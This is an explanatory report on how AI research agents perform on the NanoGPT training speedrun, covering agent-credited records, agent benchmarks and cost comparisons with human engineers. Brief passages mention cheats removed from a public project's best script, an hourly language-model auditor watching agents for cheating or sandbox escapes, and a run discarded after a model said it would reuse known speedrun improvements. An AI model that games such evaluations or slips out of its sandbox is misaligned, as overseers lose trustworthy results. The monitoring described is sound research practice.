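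Later work suggests that the harness may have held these models back. Zhao also co-wrote *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study by Weco AI, the company that developed AIDE. In the study, one agent rewrote the code of another, starting from a simplified AIDE that always continued from its best script. A program graded each new version on a set of machine-learning and programming tasks and kept it only if it beat the best so far. Over eight days and 99 proposed rewrites, the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The changes included a new rule for choosing which script to work on next and better ways to manage the agent's memory. The agent being rewritten used the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, throughout, so the improvement came from the harness. The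 final version also did better than the original on four benchmarks that were not used to select it. Srikanth and colleagues did not test it on the speedrun tasks, so we don't know how much a better harness would help there.

Researchers have run 2026 models on the speedrun in open-ended tests, where the agent has to find its own improvements, and the results vary greatly. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists a recipe by Claude Fable 5 that needs 2,726 steps on the optimizer track, down from 3,290. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the company Intology, agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress. Neither result measures how well a current agent can implement a change described to it.

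A smaller rerun could answer that question. Testing one model with pseudocode and one search method three times on each task would take 57 searches. At the original average of ten hours on eight GPUs per search, that is about 4,600 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the full study's compute. METR counts 56 more records set between the benchmark's last one and March 2026, and using the newest of these would reduce contamination.

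## Have agents set new speedrun records?

To set a new record, an agent has to beat every previous attempt, and nobody can give it a hint. By April 2026, the official history of the wall-clock track listed 77 records. Four were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person, and all four were small improvements. Researchers and companies have reported other improvements by agents that don't appear in that history. The record has since fallen from 86 seconds to a reported 6.7 seconds.

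### How 36 people made training 31 times faster

Thirty-six contributors set the 77 records, which together amount to a 31-fold speedup. For METR's classification, a researcher reviewed the code behind every record with help from Claude Code and rated how non-obvious each idea was.

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopted widely | The Muon optimizer |
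| Deep | A new idea, or an unexpected use of one from elsewhere | Bigram Hash Embedding, which looks up learned information for each pair of neighbouring tokens |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | A batch size that grows in three phases |
| Shallow | A library upgrade or a retuned setting | Cutting the limit on output scores from 30 to 15 |

Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster. Speedups multiply, so the deep and breakthrough ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5, and Muon alone gave 1.26. The ratings are one person's judgement and don't measure usefulness. Adopting FlexAttention cut training time by 30%, but PyTorch's engineers had already done the difficult work of building it.

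METR's other scale sorts ideas by origin, as imported, adapted or invented. FlashAttention 3, a faster way to compute attention, was imported. The skip connections were adapted from the U-Net, an image-processing network, and Paired Head Attention was invented. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, which mostly came from catching up with published research. The work has also moved from the model's architecture towards optimizers and GPU kernels, the small programs that do the GPU's arithmetic.

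### How a record becomes official

One small record set by a human shows how records are tested. In January 2026, dhruvji (2026), in *[New Record] Removing H2D Movement in Bigram Hash Embedding (-0.25s)*, proposed moving one calculation from the CPU to the GPU, which saved a data transfer for every batch. The proposal included seven runs of the new script and six of the old. After the main script changed, dhruvji repeated the test with eight runs of the new script and six of the old. The new script averaged 95.75 seconds and the old one 96.03. The p-value for reaching the target loss was 0.0098, just under the 0.01 limit.

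A maintainer merged the change in February and credited it with saving 0.3 seconds. The new official time of 92.1 seconds is the previous record of 92.4 minus that saving, although dhruvji's own machine had never run the script that fast. A time measured on another machine therefore can't go straight onto the official list.

### The four agent records

All four records came from systems that companies had built for this kind of research, rather than from general coding assistants. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the records since January 2025 and is the source of the times below.

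| Agent | Company | Main change | Record, in seconds | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Hiverge AI | Faster communication between GPUs, new gates on skip connections, more 16-bit arithmetic | 159.4 to 157.5 | 1.2% |
| Locus | Intology | One kernel for several steps of the loss calculation | 106.9 to 105.9 | 0.9% |
| Aster | Aster Lab | Better memory access in kernels | 92.1 to 91.68 | 0.5% |
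| Station | Dualverse AI | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter sequences early in training | 90.96 to 89.76 | 1.3% |

Hiverge's record came from several small improvements. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that the gates saved roughly one second, and the 16-bit arithmetic and a faster optimizer step saved half a second each. Locus's change is a standard technique called fusion. A GPU that runs several kernels in a row has to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back, and combining them into one kernel avoids most of that traffic.

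Together, the agents' four records made training about 4% faster, out of a total speedup of 31-fold. A fairer comparison covers only the 41 records from Hiverge's to Station's, because the agents started after the easy gains had been made. The 37 of these with no agent credited cut training time by a median of 1.1%, in the middle of the agents' range. But they include every large cut in that period, such as the 5.3% from Bigram Hash Embedding.

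METR rated all four agent records shallow or moderate, and classed none as an invention. This is weak evidence that agents lack deep ideas. About a third of the later records were inventions, so four records picked at random would include no inventions about 20% of the time.

Station's most interesting find was a bug that made the compiled code silently ignore the script's window_size setting. A compiler can cause this by fixing a value when it first translates the program, so that later changes do nothing and raise no error. Anyone who tuned such a setting would have been comparing identical programs and mistaking seed noise for a real effect. People had missed the bug for months. Finding it was more like the repairs Karpathy's agent made to nanochat than like choosing a better value for a setting.

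### What shared credit leaves out

The official history credits each of the four records to an agent and a person. *Modded-NanoGPT*, for example, lists Hiverge alongside a human contributor. These credits don't show how much of the work the agent did. The person might have only checked and submitted the result, or they might have picked the idea, thrown out dozens of bad versions and rewritten the good one.

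The record history also leaves out failed attempts, so an agent that found its improvement on the third attempt would leave the same entry as one that needed 3,000. None of the four teams disclosed how much computing its agent used, and a company whose agent found nothing had no reason to publish. People's failed ideas are missing as well, so no one can calculate a success rate for agents or people from the history.

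The count of four could also understate AI's share of the work, because METR counted a record as an agent's only if the official history credited an agent. If a contributor had a coding assistant write a kernel and submitted it under their own name, the record would count as human.

### Improvements reported outside the official history

In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) report a new best time from OpenAI's o3. They started from the leading script of August 2025 and ran an evolutionary search. In each step, a program picks an earlier version of the script, the language model edits it, and the result joins the pool of versions available for later edits. The search produced about 900 scripts over 90 rounds. To prevent cheating, the test program supplied its own data, loss function and attention masks.

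The best program took 172.68 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the script it started from. That is a difference of 2.5 seconds, though Jin and colleagues call it a three-second improvement. The main change was to store the large matrices that Muon updates as 16-bit numbers, which GPUs process faster than 32-bit ones. After the first 20 rounds, the researchers had the model describe an idea in words before writing code. Far more programs failed after that, but the ones that worked were faster. In shorter searches of 50 rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 173.28 seconds, GPT-5 Thinking 174.48 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 174.78.

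The speedup is plausible, but the claim to a record is weak. Jin and colleagues list the winner's loss as 3.280, which is right on the target, and a script with that loss would almost always fail the speedrun's significance test. A search through 900 programs is also likely to turn up some lucky seeds. The official record was already about 141 seconds by October 2025, two months before the paper came out, and Brunborg's list has no 172.68-second entry.

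Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) makes a stronger claim. In June 2026 the company reported a speedrun time of 77.5 seconds, against a record of 79.7. That 2.8% cut is more than twice the largest among the four credited records. Recursive's system runs many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones, and checks each gain for cheating and luck before building on it.

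The official status of this result is doubtful. Wang (2026), posting on the day of the announcement, gave the time as 77.34 seconds and linked to the speedrun's repository. But the history Brunborg lists goes from 79.68 seconds to 79.2 and then to 76.26, with no entry at 77.5 or 77.34. Either the maintainers credited the work with a different time or it never became an official record.

Recursive's result on Karpathy's autoresearch task is more impressive. The comparison there was with autoresearch@home, a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had been improving the same script. Recursive removed some minor cheats from the project's best version and ran it with ten seeds, for an average of 0.9372 val_bpb. Its own system reached 0.9109. The gap is about 26 times the seed noise that Gao and colleagues estimated for this script, so luck can't explain it. (Both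 scores come from a B200, a newer and faster GPU, so they aren't comparable with the scores around 0.975 from H100s and H200s.)

The system also started from a much worse baseline, a plain transformer with a standard optimizer, and cut val_bpb from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's best. Recursive acknowledges that the system may not have rediscovered the techniques independently, because its language models may already have known many of them. A third benchmark scores 235 GPU kernels on a scale where 1 is the hardware's estimated limit. The system raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754.

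Agents have also beaten the human record on the optimizer track, where Prime Intellect's reached 2,930 steps in May 2026 against a human 2,990.

### From 86 seconds to 40

After METR's count ended at 86 seconds, 14 more records brought the time down to 67.56 seconds. Most saved about a second or less. The biggest improvement saved six seconds, mainly by shrinking part of the attention calculation and doing more of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

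The next record cut the time by 41%, to 39.9 seconds. It combined several changes with a new set of optimizer methods called ANVIL.

| Change | How it saves time |
|---|---|
| Sampled softmax early in training | The model scores a sample of the vocabulary at each step instead of every token |
| 8-bit arithmetic throughout the feed-forward layers | GPUs multiply 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones |
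| A hashed n-gram table with 84.6 million rows | The model looks up learned information about the last few tokens instead of computing it |
| Fewer layers and narrower attention | Each step takes less computation |
| CUDA-graph capture | The GPU replays a recorded sequence of operations, without waiting for the CPU to launch each one |

The speedrun no longer produces models much like GPT-2. The n-gram table alone would contain more numbers than the 124 million parameters of the speedrun's original model, even if each row held only two.

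### N-gram hints

In October 2026 Brunborg reported a time of 6.7 seconds, an 83% cut. That is a slightly larger proportional reduction than all the earlier ones since January 2025 combined.

While the GPUs train the model, Brunborg uses the machine's mostly idle CPUs to build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text. For each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens), the table records which tokens came next and how often. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This is a form of retrieval, because the model uses stored text as well as its parameters.

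Longer n-grams give better hints but match less often. Brunborg mentions that the validation text includes Shylock's line from *The Merchant of Venice*, "If you prick us, do we not bleed?" The table might contain the following entries (the counts are invented, and words stand in for tokens):

| Preceding words | Times in the table | Most common next word | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 150,000,000 | be | 8% |
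| do we not | 9,000 | have | 12% |
| prick us, do we not | 60 | bleed | 97% |

A small model that trains for seconds will almost never learn this line, because it sees such a passage at most once. Brunborg found that on such passages, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, so it gave the right token a probability of 1 to 3%. With hints, the loss was 0.03 to 0.19, and the probability was 83 to 97%.

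The speedrun's target is an average loss of 3.28 over all tokens, so a model that predicts some tokens almost perfectly can do worse on the rest and still reach it. If hints bring the loss down to 0.1 on a tenth of the tokens, the other nine-tenths need only average 3.63. A model gets to 3.63 much sooner than to 3.28, because loss falls fastest at the start of training. According to Brunborg, most of the gain comes from ordinary short phrases, such as those in birthday wishes and advertisements, and little comes from famous quotations.

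Whether this is still the same contest is debatable. The table stores far more text than the model trains on, and the model and the table reach the 3.28 loss together. But the rules allow almost any change that doesn't alter the stream of training and validation text, and earlier records also used n-gram tables, though the contents of those tables were learned. The 6.7 seconds is Brunborg's own figure, and a record becomes official only when a maintainer merges it.

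It is also unclear how much of the recent progress came from AI. Brunborg's history describes what changed in each record, including the one at 39.9 seconds, but not who or what came up with the change. Brunborg describes the hints in the first person, as an individual's project, though a coding agent could have helped. METR's attribution is still the clearest, but it predates the large cuts. It includes no record set by an agent alone.

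## How much of the human progress do agents recover on their own?

The record history can't show how good agents are without help, but an experimenter can find out by starting many agents from the same script, under the same rules, with nobody stepping in. Prime Intellect did this in August 2026 on the optimizer track, which counts training steps. Its best agent recovered 82% of the progress people had made. In May, agents in a test called *NanoGPT-Bench* had recovered 9.3%, but the two tests differ too much for the figures to show a trend.

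### 153 runs with no internet access

Prime Intellect tested 18 models in 153 runs, each on a machine with eight H200 GPUs. The longest published run lasted 8.7 days. Every agent began with a rulebook and the same well-tuned script, which used the Muon optimizer. A single message told it to keep lowering the number of steps and never to stop or ask for help. If the agent got stuck, a program sent the message again.

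The agents knew that a better method existed, but they had no description of it. A sandbox blocked all network traffic except calls to the language model, so they couldn't look up papers or other people's entries. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, agents could read human submissions and needed new ones to keep improving. The company deliberately removed that access this time, suspecting that it had discouraged original ideas. It also tried a few runs with a tool for searching papers and found the models slightly more creative without it.

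A new record had to pass the company's eight-run test. For a while, another language model also audited every run once an hour. The company switched off this auditor after hundreds of reports with no cheating or escapes from the sandbox.

### From steps to a percentage

The starting script needed 3,290 steps to pass the test, and the best human claim at the time was 2,600. The share of the gap that an agent closed is

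(3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600).

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the training run to 2,726 steps. It saved 564 steps, or 81.7% of the 690 that people had saved. This made the run 17% shorter, compared with 21% for people.

The human figure is uncertain, which makes the percentage uncertain too. It came from a submission that the contest's maintainers had not yet accepted, and Prime Intellect doesn't report running it through its own test. The starting script needed 40 more steps under that test than on the public leaderboard. If the human recipe also needed 40 more, the gap would be 650 steps and Fable 5 would have closed 87% of it.

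The choice of human record matters much more. In May the best human result was 2,990 steps. Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, all beat that in August without seeing any human entries. They fell short of the August human record only because people had cut another 390 steps since May.

### Strong and weak models

This table shows the best run for each selected model, from the results Prime Intellect published in August. An experiment is one test of a recipe.

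| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Gap closed | Steps at the end | Gap closed | Days | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 41% | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 | 811 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 36% | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 | 292 |
| Kimi K3 (in Kimi Code) | 3,135 | 22% | 2,974 | 46% | 5.1 | 713 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 16% | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 | 427 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 19% | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 | 963 |
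| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 25% | 3,105 | 27% | 2.0 | 213 |
| GLM 5.2 | 3,200 | 13% | 3,150 | 20% | 1.8 | 194 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 7% | 3,232 | 8% | 3.7 | 489 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 | 185 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 7% | 3,240 | 7% | 1.6 | 187 |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days. Later steps are evidently much harder to save than early ones, so closing 82% of the gap takes less than 82% of the work. Sonnet 5 was ahead of Opus 4.8 after a day but then almost stopped improving.

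The number of experiments explains little of the difference between models. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many experiments as Opus 5 but saved fewer steps (248, compared with 370). Muse Spark 1.1 ran 489 experiments and saved 58 steps. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments and equal amounts of generated text.

The 24-hour figures compare the models more fairly than the final columns do, because every model in the table above ran for at least that long. The company launched at least three runs of most models, compared them after about a day, and continued only the most promising, so a weak model had less time to recover from a slow start. GPT-5.5's best run ended after 1.1 days, and five other models in the full results, including Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were still running when the company published the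 results.

### How much of the ranking is luck?

Two runs of the same model in the same harness were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. The causes include seed noise and the agent's own choices, which can make runs diverge from the first hour.

If that is the average difference and the results follow a bell curve, a single run has a standard deviation of about 48 steps, and the best of three runs would be about 41 steps better than a typical one. A single one-day run of one of these models should therefore close about six percentage points less of the gap than the table shows.

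By the same estimate, the difference between two models' best-of-three results would have a standard deviation of about 51 steps. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 35 steps after a day, which could easily be chance. It led GPT-5.5 by 224 steps, more than four standard deviations. The experiment separates strong models from weak ones, which is all Prime Intellect claims, but it doesn't reliably rank models whose results are close.

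For the same reason, the effect of the harness is unclear. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps in the company's own harness, Prime Agent, and 2,974 in Kimi Code. That difference of 44 steps is smaller than the usual difference between two runs in the same harness. Prime Agent may well help, because it gives the model a Python session that stays open, so the model can write functions early in a run and use them days later.

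Comparing each model with its predecessor gives the clearest evidence of progress. These are the best results after 24 hours.

| Older model | Newer model | Further steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8: 3,180 | Claude Opus 5: 3,045 | 135 |
| Kimi K2.7: 3,240 | Kimi K3: 3,135 | 105 |
| GPT-5.5: 3,234 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3,160 | 74 |

The average improvement over the three pairs is 105 steps. With the noise estimated above, that average would have a standard deviation of about 29 steps, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Each pair also used the same harness. Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5, but its run had lasted only 0.6 days.

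### What the better agents did differently

Most of the models found similar ideas. They tried better ways of rescaling the optimizer's updates, upper and lower limits on the size of weights and updates, schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. They differed in how they tested these ideas and what they concluded from the results.

Weaker models often gave up on a family of ideas after one run. They also discarded gains too small to set a record alone. Stronger models repeated borderline results on three seeds, and did eight runs only when their estimate of the noise justified it.

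Suppose a change lowers the true loss by 0.001, and each run has a standard deviation of 0.0013, as implied by the company's acceptance margin. A rough calculation can then estimate how often the better recipe would look worse in a single test.

| Runs of each recipe | Chance that the real gain looks like a loss |
|---|---|
| One | 29% |
| Three | 17% |
| Eight | 6% |
| One, on a shared seed (if results correlate at 0.9) | 4% |

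An agent that tests ten such changes once each will wrongly reject about three. This loss matters because small gains add up, even though none of them would have set a record alone.

The last row assumes a high correlation, but it shows why agents benefit from studying the noise themselves. The rulebook's noise estimate was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise instead of trusting the estimate. In 42, it also discovered that reruns on one seed vary much less, a fact Prime Intellect had deliberately left out of the rulebook.

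The runs that measured the noise mostly ranked near the top. A more capable model might both measure the noise and get better results, so this doesn't prove that measuring it helped. Adding a noise measurement requirement to a weaker model's rulebook would test this directly.

### Old failures and old parts

A result in this kind of search applies only to the recipe it was tested on. The stronger models acted on this by retrying ideas that had failed and removing parts that had once worked.

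Opus 5 set a new record by revisiting β₂, which controls how quickly old values fade from an optimizer's running average of squared gradients. Fable 5 saved 31 steps with one late retest. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new form of normalization had made them useless. After each merge, the strongest agents removed components one at a time to see which still helped.

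An idea can also fail because the agent wrote it badly. Scaling bugs in Grok 4.5's own code twice made row normalization, a useful way of rescaling updates, fail. Kimi K3 was more careful with SOAP, an optimizer that rotates the gradients into a more convenient set of directions before rescaling them. Its first version ended with a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for Muon. Kimi K3 suspected a bug, so it tested SOAP on a small made-up problem with a known answer and found that the updates were almost at right angles to the gradient, so the optimizer was barely moving downhill. It changed the code to rebuild one of SOAP's running averages after each rotation, and the loss in real training fell to 3.57. That was still far worse than Muon, so Kimi K3 dropped SOAP.

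Several agents built small simulations like this one to avoid spending GPU time on bad ideas. The simulations helped find mistakes but didn't reliably predict what would train well. The Muon optimizer repeatedly applies a polynomial to each update, which pushes the update's singular values towards 1 so that it has a similar strength in every direction. Kimi K3 calculated that the polynomial's standard coefficients left the singular values between 0.68 and 1.13. It searched for better coefficients and found some that brought them all between 0.999 and 1.001.

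In training, the cleaner version did slightly worse, with a loss of 3.2890 against 3.2868. Kimi K3 ran it only once, so seed noise could explain the difference unless both versions used the same seed. But the improvement in the mathematics clearly did not produce a large gain in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried two corrections to the same calculation, and both raised the loss.

### No new method

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Every winning technique resembled something already in the literature, which surprised Prime Intellect because the models seemed to understand optimizers deeply. The company can't tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the contest.

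The contest may have discouraged agents from trying risky ideas. An agent that must keep lowering a number has little reason to spend two days on an idea that will probably fail, and known techniques were enough to close most of the gap.

Even so, the result is more informative than the absence of inventions among the four agent records on the other track. Four records could lack an invention by chance, whereas here dozens of long runs, with no human entries to copy, converged on much the same set of ideas. Some of those ideas may still have come from the models' training data. In the July talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) described the optimizer track as only a few months old, so most of its entries were probably too recent to be in that data, but the papers behind them were often old enough to be included.

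### The 9.3% on NanoGPT-Bench

Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench* gave agents a harder version of the problem. They had about 2.7 days on one machine with eight H100s, also without internet access, to match five months of human progress on the wall-clock track. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and an autoresearch agent recovered 9.3% of that progress.

The agents spent most of their compute on hyperparameter tuning. Claude Code and the autoresearch agent discussed changes to the algorithm more often than Codex did, but tended to avoid implementing them. The agents in the August experiment had a different weakness: they implemented new optimizer components but chose familiar ones.

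| | August experiment | *NanoGPT-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Training steps | Training time |
| Permitted changes | Optimizer, schedules, initialization and related settings | Almost anything except the data |
| Time per run | Up to 8.7 days | About 2.7 days |
| Human progress to match | 3,290 to 2,600 steps | Five months of wall-clock records |
| Share recovered | 7% to 82%, from the best run of each model | 9.3% |

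Which ideas count as improvements depends on whether a track measures steps or wall-clock time. Suppose a new optimizer needs 10% fewer steps, but each step takes 12% longer. That is a 10% improvement on the optimizer track, but training takes 0.8% longer on the wall-clock track (0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008).

Agents that mostly tune settings should also do better on the optimizer track, where settings are a large part of what participants may change. Wall-clock records depend on GPU kernels, the model's architecture and new software as well as settings. Brunborg's list of records includes a 2025 PyTorch upgrade that cut the time from 178 to 173.8 seconds, and an agent without internet access can't download an upgrade.

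The models differed too. Prime Intellect still described Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol as new in August, three months after *NanoGPT-Bench* appeared. The older GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap on the optimizer track, so an average or weak model can score about as badly there as agents did on Intology's test. These results don't show how much of the difference between 9.3% and 82% comes from better models and how much from the easier track, the longer runs or continuing the best run.

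The percentage of human progress that an agent recovers also depends on the current human record. Suppose an agent had started from the 86-second wall-clock record of early 2026 and saved eight seconds.

| Human record used for comparison | Share of human progress recovered |
|---|---|
| 67.56 seconds | 43% |
| 39.9 seconds | 17% |
| 6.7 seconds (Brunborg's October time) | 10% |

The agent's work is identical in every row. Both of these benchmarks fixed their human endpoint, which avoids the problem within each benchmark's own results, but two benchmarks with different endpoints will still give the same agent different scores.

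### Models released since August

The August experiment included no Google models and predated GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a NanoGPT test in which the agent has one H100 and tries to reach a target loss in the shortest training time. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The score in that test is yet another kind of percentage. It is the share of the starting script's training time that the agent removes:

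(t_baseline − t_trial) / t_baseline,

with anything below zero counted as zero. A perfect score would require training a model in no time at all. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means that it trains about 3.6 times as fast as the starting script. An agent that scored 50% would have recovered 69% of the human saving, so a reader who took the 50% as a share of human progress would underrate the agent. OpenAI adds that the task is small and doesn't show that Astra could design and run the training of a frontier model.

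Broader assessments of AI research ability suggest that results from the summer will soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models were getting better at AI R&D and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

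## For the same time or money, do agents or expert engineers improve a training script more?

An agent that recovers half of human progress in a week may be worse value than an engineer, or much better value. The human records took months and involved dozens of people, so the percentage doesn't show what one person would have achieved in that week or for the same money. The few direct comparisons have had mixed results. Agents have done better on short tasks and on problems nobody had worked on before. On the speedrun's wall-clock track, which already had nearly 80 records, people got more improvement for the money than any agent METR tested in mid-2026.

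### Two, eight and 32 hours

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave people and agents the same seven machine-learning tasks, such as speeding up a fine-tuning script or writing a faster GPU kernel. Everyone started with a working solution, a machine with one to six H100s, and a way to score their progress. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat a strong solution the researchers had prepared in 24%. The agents used OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

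| Total time per task | Who did better |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents, with four times the experts' score |
| 8 hours | The experts, narrowly |
| 32 hours | The experts, with twice the best agent's score |

The 32 hours are the total for several separate attempts, and only the best one counts. For people, the last row therefore shows roughly what an employer would get by hiring four experts for a day each and keeping the best result.

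Counting only the best attempt also favored the agents. Most of their solutions scored close to zero, but they submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as people did, and a few were excellent. On the kernel task, both language models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

Both models are now far out of date, so the crossover at about eight hours isn't a guide to current agents. The pattern of agents making their gains early while people kept improving is more likely to hold.

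### Pricing a 1% improvement

In July 2026, METR, which also ran the 2024 study, proposed a measure based on this pattern, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which a person's expected improvement equals the agent's. The agent is the better choice only below that budget. The measure assumes that an agent's returns fall faster than a person's, since otherwise no such budget would exist.

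To find the budget at which agents and human experts make equal progress on the speedrun, METR had to estimate how long human improvements take. It asked two contributors, who had set 25 of the 82 records between them, how long six of those records took. They reported a total of 142 hours for a combined improvement of 9.8%, or about 14.5 hours per 1%.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind each record since January 2025 from its code and discussion. Those estimates averaged ten hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, however, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the language model's, and correcting for this gives about 16 hours. METR values an hour at $150, based on a junior AI researcher's salary of $300,000 a year, so

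16 hours × $150 = $2,400 per 1%,

which it rounds up to $2,500. The price seems to have stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Before record 19 it was only about $200, because contributors were mostly bringing in techniques that other people had already developed.

Suppose an agent improves quickly at first and then slows down. The agent's results in this example are invented, and the person's are based on METR's price.

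| Budget | Person's improvement | Agent's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| $2,000 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| $10,000 | 4.0% | 1.3% |

The two cross between $2,000 and $3,000. If the agent's improvement rises in a straight line over that stretch, it equals the person's when

1.0 + 0.1 × (x − 2,000)/1,000 = x/2,500,

which gives x ≈ $2,670. Both have then improved the script by about 1.07%.

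An employer who could use both should switch from the agent to a person earlier, at around $1,000, when the agent has found a 0.9% improvement. Over the next $1,000, the agent would add only 0.1 percentage points, while a person would add 0.4. The first 0.9% would have cost $2,250 in human labor, so the agent has saved $1,250. METR calls this the cost saving and considers it closer to an agent's real economic value than the horizon is, but it is harder to estimate.

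### Six runs from record 78

METR tested six models on the script of record 78, which officially trains in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on GPU time and language-model usage. Experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. Whenever an agent reported a script as an improvement, METR then re-ran that script at least 40 times.

| Model | Improvement after re-running | Expenditure horizon |
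|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

The other two models, one of which was GPT-5.2, also made real gains, with horizons of at least $600. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 during their runs came only from selecting lucky results.

METR estimates that $10,000 of human labor would have bought a 4% improvement. People would also have been faster. Opus 4.8 worked around the clock for up to five days to find a 1.5% improvement. At 16 hours per 1%, a person would need 24 hours, or three working days, to do the same.

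METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes by the two best models would be acceptable as contributions. These are the larger changes, with the gains METR estimated during the runs.

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter schedule, with a larger share of steps on long contexts | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Opus 4.8 | Narrower attention window in the last stage | 0.6% | Acceptable, but less general |
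| Opus 4.8 | Training past the end of the schedule until the loss reaches the target | 0.55% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's weights for the final check | 0.5% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing parts of the network when the loss is almost at the target | 0.5% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of training data | 0.4% | Good |

The maintainer liked the data-loading change best. GPT-5.5 found it by checking the step times in its training logs, much as a human contributor might. The maintainer would merge about 70% of the changes but found most of them unoriginal and of little use for other models. The rejected changes were among the larger ones, so only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's would remain. Those are speedups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%, worth $2,250 and $1,250 at the human price.

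The agents probably didn't make these gains by recalling known improvements. METR first started agents from record 12, a script that trains in about five minutes, but discarded the results after Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none could name any, even though Opus 4.8's training data runs to May 2026.

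### How much depends on the human price

METR describes its human price as highly uncertain, and recalculated the two best horizons with other prices.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that comparisons between models should hold even if the price of human labor is wrong, and finds that the models' order stays roughly the same. But the two models swap places in the first row, and Opus 4.8's horizon falls by a factor of 27 when the price falls by a factor of 2.5. This happens because the agent's early progress was slow enough for cheap human labor to overtake it almost at once. Opus 4.8's $14,400 is also more than METR spent on any run, so it must be based on the assumption that the agent would make little or no further progress.

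At the higher prices, the horizon mainly reflects the size of the agent's gain. An agent that finds a 1% gain and then stops has a horizon of $2,500 whether it spent $50 or $2,000. For the same reason, METR expects that a more efficient harness would cut the cost of each run without changing the horizon much. Its harness was probably wasteful, because agents with constant access to 32 GPUs tended to keep them busy.

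The human price leaves out GPU costs, while the agents' budgets include every experiment. Both contributors spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs over all their records. Including that would raise the price only slightly, by perhaps $200 per 1% if the six records are typical. Counting thinking time, which is also left out, could double the price. One contributor estimated about 500 hours of reflection and discussion over a year in which he set 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the 24 hours of direct work that the six records took on average. METR's figures also exclude the work of researchers whose papers inspired some records, and of people who tried but never set one.

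METR also has reservations about the agents. Record 78 already included improvements by earlier agents, which may have left less for a new agent to find. But OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun, and doing so would make an agent look better than it is at new problems. The horizon also covers only agents working alone.

The main limitation of the result is that METR did not include Claude Fable 5 or any later model. In Prime Intellect's experiment, Fable 5 saved more than twice as many steps in its first day as Opus 4.8 did.

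### Speedup tests in system cards

AI companies test their own models on similar work. In one test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5 made the training of a small AI model 69.61 times faster, according to a summary by Data Science Dojo, a company that teaches data science.

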